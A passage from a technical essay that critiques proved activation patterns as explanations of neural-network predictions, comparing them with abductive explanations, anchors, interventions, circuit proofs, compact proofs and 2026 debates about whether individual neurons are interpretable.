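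Geng and colleagues illustrate the point with a test image labelled 7 that, according to the caption, follows the verified pattern for the digit 1. Their table makes this doubtful, because it lists no images of other digits that follow the proved pattern, at δ = 0.99. Eight such images follow the coarser pattern at δ = 1, but Marabou found a counterexample to that pattern. Most likely, the 7 is one of these eight and the word "verified" in the caption is a mistake. The image and the table may instead come from different networks, since the experiments used two. Either way, the example is poor evidence that a proved pattern has admitted a wrong digit, though the table covers only 10,000 images and so cannot show that this never happens.

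Geng and colleagues argue that the labels are wrong in such cases. For each digit, they show a few images that follow another digit's pattern, and they argue that a person would classify these images as the network does. Some MNIST labels are doubtful. But Geng and colleagues chose these examples for being interesting, and the table has 208 such matches at δ = 1, so the examples do not show that the labels are wrong in general.

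Relabelling would not help with images that show no digit. The MNIST networks in these experiments take 784 pixel values and have 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. Each of those neurons receives one weighted sum of the pixels, so there are at least 784 − 256 = 528 independent ways to change an image without changing the value of any neuron. Adding a large multiple of such a change to a 1 that follows the proved pattern produces an image that looks nothing like a 1. Every neuron keeps its value, so the new image still follows the pattern and the network still predicts 1. If "the entire input space" means every list of 784 numbers, the supposed definition of a 1 includes infinitely many meaningless images. Limiting pixels to values between 0 and 1 leaves less room for such changes but does not rule them out.

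### Fixing input features instead of neurons

Related research on abductive explanations applies the same logic to the input. An abductive explanation is a set of input features, such as pixels, whose current values guarantee the prediction however the other features vary within some domain. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses a ball around the input as the domain, while *Slice and Explain* (2026) lets each of the other features take any value in its full range.

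The choice of domain can change the answer completely. Take the input (1, −1) on the small network:

- If each coordinate can vary by up to 0.8, class 1 wins everywhere, so the empty set of features is sufficient.
- If each can vary by up to 1, the domain includes the tie at (0, 0), so the empty set fails. Fixing x1 = 1 is enough, and so is fixing x2 = −1.
- If they can take any value, the explanation needs both features. With only x1 fixed, (1, 2) gets class 2, and with only x2 fixed, (−2, −1) gives a tie.

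The middle case also shows that minimal explanations are not unique here either. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) gives an example of one prediction with two minimal explanations. The standard search it describes is Coarsen applied to features instead of neurons, and the order in which features are considered affects the result here too. On one MNIST network, an established method that removes pixels in this way produced explanations averaging 280 of the 784 pixels. When Boumazouza and colleagues discarded pixels in batches before applying the same method, the average fell to 224.

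Asking for the smallest explanation would narrow the choice, but the middle case above has two of equal size. Finding the smallest one also takes a lot of computation. Even checking whether one set is sufficient takes a verification query, which *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) cites as the main obstacle to explaining larger networks. Finding the smallest set for a general network is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, as *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes. Problems in this class involve deciding whether some choice works against every possible response. Here, the choice is a small set of features, and it must work for all values of the other features. Researchers believe these problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

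Unlike activation patterns, abductive explanations cannot restate the prediction, because they consist of input features, which are as far from the output as possible. They can still be trivial if they fix every feature, as in "the network predicted 7 because the input was exactly this image". Requiring minimality rules out this case unless every pixel is necessary. But minimality does not stop a pattern from restating the prediction, since {P active} is minimal.

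However, abductive explanations apply to far fewer inputs. An explanation that fixes 224 pixels at their exact values covers variations on one image, and hardly any other handwritten digit will match it, whereas a pattern for a class can cover hundreds of test images. Abductive explanations also do not describe the network's internal state, so step 1 of the argument does not apply to them.

### Rules tested on samples

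*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains the predictions of any model with rules that people can read, but does not prove that the rules hold. An anchor is a set of conditions on the input under which the prediction almost always stays the same. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the presence of "not" and "bad". The method keeps those two words, replaces others with random words of the same part of speech, and measures how often the model still predicts a positive review. It accepts the rule once the samples give enough confidence that this share is at least 95%.

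| | Proved activation pattern | Abductive explanation | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds fixed | on/off states of some neurons | exact values of some input features | readable conditions, such as words or an age range |
| Lets vary | the rest of the network's state | the other features, in a ball or over their full ranges | the other features, by random sampling |
| Guarantees | the class, for every input in the domain | the class, for every input in the domain | the same prediction for most samples, with high confidence |

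Gopinath and colleagues describe their closed patterns as anchors that carry a formal guarantee and reveal the network's internals. Without the guarantee, two anchors for different predictions can apply to the same input, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. If two patterns are proven over the same domain to entail different predictions, no input in that domain can satisfy both.

Most of the other objections also apply to anchors. Several anchors can fit one prediction, and the method prefers the one with the widest coverage. Among patterns, that criterion would favour {P active}. Some anchors are too long to be much use. For one person whom a model gave a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor needed nine of twelve possible conditions. Anchors also concern the model's prediction, not the truth. Ribeiro and colleagues kept the parts of a dog photograph that made up the anchor for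 "beagle" and laid another picture over the rest. The network was over 90% confident that some of the resulting images showed beagles, including images of dogs underwater and dogs with human bodies.

There is evidence that anchors help people, but no such evidence for patterns. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict what a model would do on new inputs, with "I don't know" as an option. In one task, the model answered questions about an image. After seeing one anchor, students were right in 93% of the predictions they made, compared with 61.5% with no explanation and 57.5% with one from LIME, a method that approximates the model by a weighted sum near one input. Students with an anchor also made fewer predictions, because they could tell when the rule did not apply.

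A person could not take this test with an activation pattern until the pattern was translated into input features, like the three values in the collision-avoidance example. Checking whether a new image follows the pattern requires running the network at least as far as the pattern's last layer, and finishing the run to get the prediction takes little extra work. *Prophecy* calls the translated kind of result a "formal explanation" too.

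Such a translation can be longer than a direct abductive explanation. For the earlier input (1, −1), with each coordinate free to vary by up to 1, fixing either feature alone guarantees class 1. Guaranteeing the pattern {N11 active, N12 inactive} requires fixing both, since (1, 0) and (2, −1) each make N12 active. Any set of features that guarantees a proved pattern also guarantees the class, so the shortest explanation through a pattern is never shorter than the shortest direct one. However, each check through a pattern takes less computation, because the solver needs only the layers up to the pattern.

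## Is a neuron in a proved pattern a cause of the prediction?

A proved pattern shows that whenever certain neurons are in certain states, the network predicts a certain class, but not that those neurons help to produce the prediction. Testing that requires changing a neuron's value to see whether the scores change, which a verification query never does.

### Constraining and clamping

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng and colleagues write that they "force a neuron to be activated" by adding a constraint to the query. This sounds like switching the neuron on, but the constraint only removes the inputs on which the neuron is off. On the inputs that remain, the neuron is active anyway. For a single neuron N and class c, the query asks whether this is true:

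> For every x on which N is active, F_c(x) > F_j(x) for every other class j.

An intervention keeps the input and overwrites the neuron. One runs the network on x, replaces N's output with a chosen value v, and computes the later layers from there. If F(x | N := v) stands for the resulting scores, the corresponding claim is:

> For a given x and v, F_c(x | N := v) > F_j(x | N := v) for every other class j.

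A pattern can entail a prediction even if forcing its neuron to be active doesn't produce that prediction. In the small network, {N21 active} entails class 1. The input (4, 3) gives N21 = 0 and N22 = 0.2, so the network predicts class 2. Clamping N21 to 0.1 makes it active, but y1 is then 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 and the prediction is still class 2. The proof is still correct because it covers only inputs that activate N21 without clamping, and N22 is zero on all of those. Clamping N21 to 1 does give class 1. Since "active" means any positive value, an intervention has to specify the value.

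### A required neuron that affects nothing

Suppose we add a neuron C = ReLU(x1 − x2) to the first hidden layer. It computes the same value as N11 but has no outgoing connections. Because C is active exactly when N11 is, the pattern {C active, N12 inactive} entails class 1 and is minimal, just like {N11 active, N12 inactive}. But overwriting C with any value, on any input, doesn't change the scores.

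This pattern leaves N11 free, even though N11 is the neuron that matters. On (1, −1), clamping N11 to 0 turns a win for class 1 into a tie. If Coarsen starts from the signature of (1, −1) and tests N22, N21 and N11 before the other two neurons, it can return the misleading pattern, and the verifier's answers would not reveal the problem.

The example doesn't depend on C's outgoing weights all being exactly zero, which is unlikely in a trained network and easy to spot. If C adds 0.1·C to the score for class 2, the margin in favour of class 1 for inputs that follow the pattern is C − 0.1·C = 0.9·C, which is still positive. The pattern is also still minimal, since (0, 0) still gives a tie and (4, 3) still gets class 2. So a minimal pattern for class 1 requires C to be active, although C's only effect is to help class 2. The proof needs C because its state carries information about the input,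 regardless of what C does to the later layers.

### A state that no input produces

Interventions can also give information when a pattern is vacuous. No input activates both N21 and N22, so the pattern {N21 active, N22 active} entails every class. Clamping the two neurons to (1, 2) gives scores of −1 and 1, so the network predicts class 2. Clamping them to (2, 1) gives class 1. These results hold for any input and show that the output layer compares the two neurons' values.

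It is debatable how much such a result explains, since the network never enters this state when it runs normally. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, mention a similar criticism of the common practice of setting neuron values to zero, which is that such values may never have occurred in training. An intervention is easier to interpret when it uses values that the neurons take together on some input.

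### Are essential neurons causes?

Geng and colleagues criticise activation maximisation, a method that looks for inputs that strongly excite a neuron, because it can at best establish a correlation between a pattern and an output, "but not causality". The criticism is fair, but proving a pattern does not establish causality either. A proof shows that a correlation found in data holds without exception, as it does for {C active, N12 inactive}.

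*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* makes a stronger claim. After introducing essential neurons, Geng and colleagues write that the causal links between neurons and predictions are "not only identified but also verified", although the abstract mentions only "potential causal links" between neurons and robustness.

Their definition doesn't support this. A neuron counts as essential if at least one minimal pattern fixes it, so even the unconnected copy C is essential. If N is essential, then two things are true for some pattern P that fixes N:

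- Every input that follows P gets class c.
- Some input meets all of P's other requirements, puts N in the opposite state and does not get class c.

Both are statements about which inputs get which class. The input in the second statement can differ from a given image in every pixel and in the states of hundreds of other neurons. Even in the small network, (1, −1) and (4, 3) differ in the states of N12, N21 and N22, so comparing them cannot show which of the three changes altered the prediction. The definition does support the claim that, once the other neurons in P are fixed, N's state gives information necessary for the proof.

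Three further checks would help to support the causal reading:

- **A path to the output.** If no chain of nonzero weights leads from the neuron to the scores, it cannot affect them. This check rules out the unconnected copy, but not the version of C that helps class 2.
- **Ablation.** Setting an active neuron to zero shows whether the prediction depends on its activity. It shows nothing about a neuron that the pattern requires to be inactive, since its output is already zero.
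- **Patching.** This replaces the neuron's value with the one it has on another input. On (4, 3), N12 is 7. Copying that value into the run on (1, −1) makes both second-layer neurons inactive, so class 1 no longer wins. N12's inactivity was therefore a cause of the win.

In a pattern of 480 neurons, changing one at a time may have no visible effect because others compensate, so a causal test would also have to change groups of neurons.

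Geng and colleagues come closest to such a test on VGG-19. They mask the neurons outside the pattern in the fully connected layers, recompute the heat maps and find that the maps barely change. Because a heat map is not a prediction, recording whether the masked network still predicts the same class would have been a more direct test.

Gopinath and colleagues note that probing, which trains a simple model to read concepts from neuron values, needs a separate step, such as intervention, to establish a causal relationship with the output. Their own rules also need such a step.

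### When a pattern proof does cover interventions

For some layer patterns, the proof also holds when the layer's values are clamped. Cheng and colleagues' shortened check treats the values at the chosen layer as free inputs. If the check succeeds on a plain feed-forward network, clamping the layer to any values that fit the pattern makes the network predict class c, whatever the original input.

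The pattern {N11 active, N12 inactive} passes this check. If N11 has any positive value v and N12 is 0, then N21 = 0.5·v and N22 = 0, so the network predicts class 1. The pattern {C active, N12 inactive} fails, because the check allows C = 1 with N11 = 0, which gives a tie. The check covers values that no input can produce, which is a drawback for verification but an advantage for a causal claim, because it separates N11 from its copy.

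Minimality also has a causal meaning here. Suppose the check succeeds for a pattern P but fails once neuron N is free. Then some layer values meet all the other requirements but do not give class c. If we overwrite N alone with a value that P allows, the layer fits P again and the network predicts c, so changing this one neuron has changed the prediction.

This argument does not work for an ordinary pattern proof, because overwriting N alone can create a combination of values that no input produces, and the proof does not cover such combinations. Even with the shortened check, the argument shows only that N can change the prediction for some combination of values, and there may be no input that produces that combination. It also doesn't apply directly to the MNIST patterns of Geng and colleagues, which span four layers.

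### Circuits with proofs

Hadad and colleagues prove statements about interventions directly. They study circuits, which are parts of a network that researchers consider responsible for some behaviour. The usual test keeps the circuit running, replaces the outputs of all other components with fixed values, and compares the scores with those of the whole network on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to cover continuous ranges instead, and define two guarantees:

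- **Input robustness.** The other components have fixed values, such as zero. For every input in a small region, the circuit's scores stay within a tolerance δ of the whole network's.
- **Patching robustness.** The circuit's input is fixed. The other components can take any values that they take together on some input in a region, and the circuit's scores must again stay within δ of the network's scores on the fixed input.

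To check the first guarantee, they give the verifier two copies of the network with a shared input, one intact and one reduced to the circuit, and use it to bound the difference in their scores. To check the second, they give the intact copy its own input and pass its values to the non-circuit components of the other copy. The circuit search works like Coarsen, except that it removes components from the circuit instead of freeing neurons in a pattern.

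They tested this with α,β-CROWN on image networks of the kind used in the verification competition and produced 100 circuits per dataset. The components were single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets. GTSRB contains images of traffic signs, and TaxiNet contains runway images for steering a taxiing aircraft. The table compares input-robust circuits with circuits that the same search found using sampled inputs.

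| Dataset | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Sampled circuits that are robust | Average time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits are robust by construction, because the search rejects any removal that the verifier cannot certify. Most sampled circuits are not robust, although making them robust takes only a few more components. Results for patching were similar. When Hadad and colleagues chose circuits by replacing the other components with zeros or average values, between 33% and 63% were patching-robust, depending on the dataset and method. The sampled searches took under a second on average.

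This method would discard the unconnected copy C, because removing it never changes the scores. Its guarantees apply near particular images and ensure only that the circuit imitates the network there. The network's prediction could change within that region, as long as the circuit's scores changed with the network's. The proved pattern for the digit 1, by contrast, guarantees the class of every input that matches it, anywhere in the input space.

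Circuits also lack the monotonicity that makes patterns easy to shrink. Fixing another neuron in a pattern only narrows the set of inputs it covers, but adding a component to a circuit changes what the circuit computes. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which the output is the exclusive-or of three components. One computes x2, which is the whole network's output, and the other two each compute x1. The first component alone is a faithful circuit. Adding one copy of x1 makes the circuit unfaithful, and adding the second makes it faithful again because the two copies cancel. A search that removes one component at a time can therefore stop with all three still in the circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity returns if a circuit must have both kinds of robustness, under certain conditions on the two regions and on how neuron values can combine. A single pass then gives a circuit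 from which no group of components can be removed.

### Compact proofs

A compact proof uses an explanation of how a network works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. Running the network on every input in a finite set gives its exact accuracy on that set. A good explanation should allow a much shorter computation that still gives a high bound.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method on 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers. Their task was to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give much more attention weight to larger numbers and copy the number with the most weight. Running a network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) sequences gives an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that uses part of this explanation guarantees 95.3% accuracy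 with about four million times less computation. A shorter proof that relies on more of the explanation guarantees about 70%.

These proofs cover an intervention that Gross and colleagues call "pessimal ablation", which replaces the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out with the values that most harm accuracy. If the bound is still high, the explained parts are enough to produce most of the right answers. A pattern proof gives no such guarantee for the neurons it leaves free, because it covers only the values they take on real inputs.

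*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) compared the method with ordinary interventions. The researchers trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. The bound was zero for roughly half of the networks, many of which turned out not to fit the explanation. An earlier explanation by other researchers gave no useful bound for any network, although interventions had seemed consistent with it. When Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network where the earlier explanation could not be true, the results still seemed consistent with it.

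A successful intervention test can be weak evidence for an explanation. Wu and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary, since a high bound strongly supports an explanation but a low one may only mean the proof was too crude. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) states that non-vacuous bounds generally require a causal explanation. This can only be true of proofs shorter than brute force, because trying every input gives the exact accuracy without any explanation.

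Compact proofs also establish that the network's answers are correct, which pattern proofs do not. This requires knowing the right answer for every input. We can know it when the task is finding the largest of four numbers, but not when it is classifying handwritten digits outside a labelled dataset. A pattern proof needs no labels and can cover images that nobody has collected.

Nobody has yet made the method work on a whole language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate it on a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the model's values at many layers with one shared list of features. The proof bounds the error of this description layer by layer:

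error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. The errors accumulate until the bound for the full model is useless, although the bounds within single feed-forward layers are not. Much of the new error arises because several features act on the same neuron. Penalising this in training helped. In the second layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance recovered by the full description, up from 10%.

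### Causal abstraction

The standard theory of such interventions is causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a foundation for interpretability and uses it to describe patching, circuit analysis and several other methods in common terms. A researcher hypothesizes that the network follows a simple algorithm and specifies which neurons hold each of its variables. In an interchange intervention, the researcher then runs the network on one input while giving some neurons the values they have on another. If the hypothesis is right, the output changes exactly as it would if the researcher made the same swap in the algorithm.

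One hypothesis is that the small network predicts class 1 if N21 is active and class 2 otherwise. On (0.1, −0.1), N21 is 0.1. If the hypothesis were right, copying that value into the run on (4, 3) would give class 1, but as calculated earlier, the network still predicts class 2. The hypothesis therefore fails as a causal account, even though {N21 active} entails class 1. Copying both N21 and N22 always gives the prediction for the input they came from, so the two values together determine the prediction.

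Each interchange tests only one pair of inputs, so these experiments usually provide evidence rather than proof. Hadad and colleagues' paired networks could in principle check all the pairs in a region at once. The standard is weaker for large language models, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the aim as approximate causal abstraction.

Language models add a further complication because researchers often replace part of the model with a network whose features are easier to interpret, then intervene on that network to trace causes. Their conclusions apply to the original model only if the two versions behave alike. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used a verifier to bound the difference for individual layers of GPT-2 and other models. The bounds covered a continuous set of internal values around those produced by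 rewordings of a sentence. They built this set separately at each layer because verifiers cannot yet propagate it through the whole model. The differences were substantial throughout GPT-2 and grew in later layers.

Retraining the stand-in for one GPT-2 layer cut the proved bound on the difference by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proved to remain among the strongest when the text was reworded. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the model, whose predicted next word changed in 21% of cases when they replaced a single word with a synonym. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* also proves statements about a transformer's internals, such as which tokens receive the most attention when the input changes slightly. But like a pattern proof, it varies the input without overwriting anything inside the network, so it does not show that this attention causes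 the prediction.

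## What the neurons in a pattern stand for

A proved pattern lists its neurons by position, for example "neuron 117 in the third layer is inactive". The proof doesn't need a description of what makes that neuron active, so anyone who wants to read the pattern as a reason for the prediction has to find the description separately. It can be as rigorous as the proof if it is given in terms of input values, but not if it is given in terms of concepts such as loops or cats.

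### Boxes of inputs

Gopinath and colleagues use a linear program to fit a box of inputs inside a closed pattern's region. Its variables are the lower limit l and upper limit h of each input. A condition such as x1 + x2 ≤ 0 holds throughout the box if it holds at the worst corner, so the program imposes each condition only there. For {N11 active, N12 inactive} on the small network, the two conditions become l1 − h2 > 0 and h1 + h2 ≤ 0. The program maximises the total width, (h1 − l1) + (h2 − l2).

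This objective can produce flat boxes. If both inputs must lie between −2 and 2, the box with the greatest total width, 4, has x1 running from −2 to 2 and x2 fixed at −2, so it is a line segment. A box with x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between −2 and −1 covers an area but has a total width of only 3. The published code also uses "≥" where the definition of an active neuron requires ">", so its box would include the corner (−2, −2), where N11 is inactive and the scores tie.

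On the collision-avoidance network, the method gave statements that domain experts validated as new properties of the network. (The full system has seven inputs, but two of them only select which of the 45 networks to run, so each box has five ranges.) Gopinath and colleagues print two examples:

- The advice is "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is 31,900 to 37,976 feet away, at 1.68 to 2.51 radians from the drone's nose, with a relative heading of −2.83 radians and a speed of 300, while the drone's speed is between 414 and 507.
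- The advice is "strong left" if the other aircraft is 499 feet away, anywhere on the right except nearly straight ahead, with a relative heading between −3.14 and 0 and a speed of at most 150, while the drone's speed is between 100 and 571.

The second example is sensible advice, since the drone turns away from a very close aircraft, but it probably lacks a proof. The 3,600 closed patterns that the solver proved all entail "clear of conflict", so this box presumably came from one of the patterns that had timed out. (The limits on its position angle are also printed in the wrong order.)

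Twenty more boxes in the appendix do come from proved patterns, and they are narrow. Sixteen fix the other aircraft's heading at exactly −3.14 radians, and the other four let it vary by 0.01. The minimal assignment described earlier covers every combination of speeds, but only at a distance of exactly 48,608 feet and one exact pair of angles.

The experts could judge these statements because they already work with distance, angle and speed. They confirmed only that the advice suits the situation. Nobody had to work out what any hidden neuron represents, because the translation replaces the neurons instead of interpreting them.

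### Why pixels are harder

A box for an MNIST image has 1,568 limits, two per pixel, and readers can't interpret pixels individually, so Gopinath and colleagues drew pictures from the boxes. Besides the lowest- and highest-value images mentioned earlier, they made versions of three training images with every pixel at the mean of its range, or at a random value below or above the mean. These new images follow the same pattern and get the same label. Boxes from closed patterns gave pictures that resemble the original. For layer patterns, they computed boxes from five images that follow the pattern, and these showed the same digit in different handwriting.

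They suggest that layer patterns may capture features common to the different versions, but did not test whether people can identify those features in the pictures. Viewers already recognise the digit in every picture, so they can easily conclude that the pattern stands for "5", but would find it hard to say which part of the 5 the neurons responded to.

Boxes also fit high-dimensional regions badly. Suppose a neuron adds up n inputs with weights of 1 or −1, and its pre-activation at the centre of the box is a positive number m. Letting every input vary by up to r can lower the sum by n·r, so r has to stay below m/n, which is m/5 for five inputs and m/784 for a 784-pixel image. In most nearby images, the changes to different pixels would largely cancel out, but the neuron has to stay active even at the corner of the box where every change lowers the sum. The box therefore leaves out most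 of the nearby images that follow the pattern.

### Naming concepts from labelled examples

Another approach is to ask people which images contain some feature, such as a loop, and then look for neuron states that occur with it. Prophecy can do this without modification because it accepts any label the user supplies for each input. If the labels record loops instead of digits, the decision tree learns patterns that predict loops. Gopinath and colleagues list this "feature-guided analysis" among the tool's applications.

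A feature rule can give a meaning to part of a proved pattern. Suppose a pattern P entails the digit 6, and a feature rule links a smaller pattern Q to loops. If P contains every requirement in Q, any input that follows P also follows Q. One could then say the network predicts 6 partly on the basis of a loop.

Unlike the link from P to Q, the link from Q to loops is uncertain, and no verifier can establish it. A solver can only check a conclusion written as a formula, and "contains a loop" exists only as human judgements about particular images. On the MNIST networks with 256 first-layer neurons, the link is false if the input can be any list of 784 numbers, because a clear 6 can be turned into visual noise without changing any neuron's value. A feature rule can therefore be true only of some natural population of images.

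Held-out data gives an upper bound on the error rate for that population. If a rule makes no errors on n independently drawn images to which it applies, the true error rate could still be about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 1% for 300 images. The test images should also separate the feature from the class. A rule thought to detect loops, but learned mostly from 6s, may instead detect 6s, and only tests on 0s, 8s and 9s would reveal the mistake. Cheng and colleagues' steering proof depended on identifying a feature correctly, since it assumed that a small classifier could tell when the road bends right.

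Shortening a rule only partly helps readers interpret it, because each condition in a *NEUROLOGIC* rule is a threshold on a numbered neuron, and someone still has to work out what that neuron represents. Heat maps like those for VGG-19 show where in a photograph the neurons respond, but viewers have to guess what the neurons are responding to.

Plausible names are also easy to find. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several standard methods produce convincing explanations even for networks with random, untrained weights. They want researchers to test findings against explicit alternatives. One such test for a pattern would be to repeat the naming on an untrained copy of the network. Verifying a pattern does not show that its name is meaningful, because a verifier can prove patterns on random networks too.

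### Neurons with several meanings

Naming neurons one at a time assumes that each has one meaning, but polysemantic neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. In the best-known case, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Because of such neurons, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

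Superposition, one proposed explanation for polysemanticity, is the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, with little overlap between combinations. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that polysemanticity is an observation that could have other causes. For example, features could lie along perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons.

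In this made-up example, four neurons represent six concepts:

| Concept | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| cat | h1, h2 |
| car | h1, h3 |
| dog | h1, h4 |
| boat | h2, h3 |
| tree | h2, h4 |
| house | h3, h4 |

Every neuron is polysemantic. If h1 is active, the image could show a cat, a car or a dog. But the pattern {h1 active, h2 active} means "cat" if each image shows only one of the six objects. An image of a car and a tree activates all four neurons, so it matches the pattern without showing a cat. Requiring h3 and h4 to be inactive excludes that image, but also excludes an image of a cat next to a car.

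Under superposition, patterns would still have meaning, but the meaning would belong to groups of neurons, and a reader would have to find the right groups. That is manageable with four neurons, but the 480-neuron pattern for the digit 0 contains 114,960 pairs, in addition to all the larger groups.

### The 2026 evidence that neurons are readable

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the famous examples Cammarata had helped to find, such as the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both.

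Retraining provides the better evidence. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable, but Cammarata found 99–100% of them easy to interpret after architectural changes that help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions of the network had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. Superposition predicts that smaller networks would instead pack unrelated things together.

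From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's value, since neurons in such models can take large negative values as well as positive ones. Many apparent oddities seem to have grown from a single starting point. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

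Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Similarly, "do it yourself" is clearly related to "diy" once one knows the history, but someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer tests. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many "expert" sub-networks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, which a second model used to distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This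 is a fairly easy test, because even a vague description can separate passages about Colorado from random ones. A harder test was to predict the neuron's value token by token. Where activations were high, the predictions recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

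### How far the objections go

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* quotes three replies that question the significance of these findings more than the numbers. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. His estimate is compatible with Cammarata's, because someone could know the topic of every neuron without knowing how the neurons combine to produce an answer.

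inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. With the same 2.9% allowance for added loss, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These figures say nothing about whether each neuron has one meaning, and inneratom-ai plans a separate test of the 90% estimate. They do show that a model with perfectly readable neurons could still use far too many of them for a person to follow.

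Neurons may be harder to interpret in older image networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that explanations of AlexNet based on neurons were less complete and less interpretable than explanations based on principal components, the directions along which a layer's values vary most.

Part of the disagreement is over how to define a neuron with a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria in use, and the same neuron can meet one and fail another. The criteria include reliably detecting one concept, behaving in a way that fits a short description, and having one causal role.

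A pattern sorts inputs by whether neurons are active, so reading it requires knowing what its neurons detect, which their outputs may not show. For example, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the John credited with the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output has one clear meaning, but using its state as a condition in a pattern would group texts about hacking with texts about the Bible.

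In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested detection more directly by using neurons to detect harmful text. They chose the neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A neuron's name is therefore a useful but imprecise guide to when it fires.

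### Reading a pattern one neuron at a time

Even if Cammarata is right, the names fit patterns imperfectly because they describe strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence at values in the top or bottom 3%. In a ReLU pattern, however, any pre-activation above zero counts as active, so "the *Titanic* neuron is active" would also cover steam engines. Raising the threshold would bring the condition closer to the name, but more inputs would then count as inactive, so a pattern that needs the neuron to be inactive could stop entailing its class.

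If 3% of the neurons in a 480-neuron pattern had no known meaning, about 14 neurons would be unexplained. In a minimal pattern, dropping any one of them breaks the entailment, so the reader cannot ignore them. The remaining 97% would describe a larger set of inputs, some of which the network assigns to another class.

It is also unclear whether the 2026 findings apply to the networks with proved patterns, because the findings come from language models and large image classifiers, while the digit patterns come from small fully connected networks. Applying the same methods to those 1,024 neurons would take little effort and would be the most direct way to find out whether a proved pattern can be interpreted.

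### Patterns over learned features

If neurons turn out to be poor units, patterns could use learned features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's values from a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the common ReLU version, each feature is itself a ReLU neuron, computed as ReLU(w·h + b), where h is the list of the layer's values. A verifier can therefore add the feature to the network with no outgoing connections and constrain its state like that of any other neuron.

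The feature f = ReLU(N11 − N12) on the small network is active when N11 is greater than N12. The pre-activation of N21, 0.5·N11 − 0.2·N12, then exceeds 0.3·N11, so N21 is active and the network predicts class 1. The pattern {f active} therefore entails class 1. In terms of the inputs, f is active exactly when x2 is negative and less than x1. This condition is easier to state than the one for {N11 active, N12 inactive}, and it covers more inputs, such as (3, −1).

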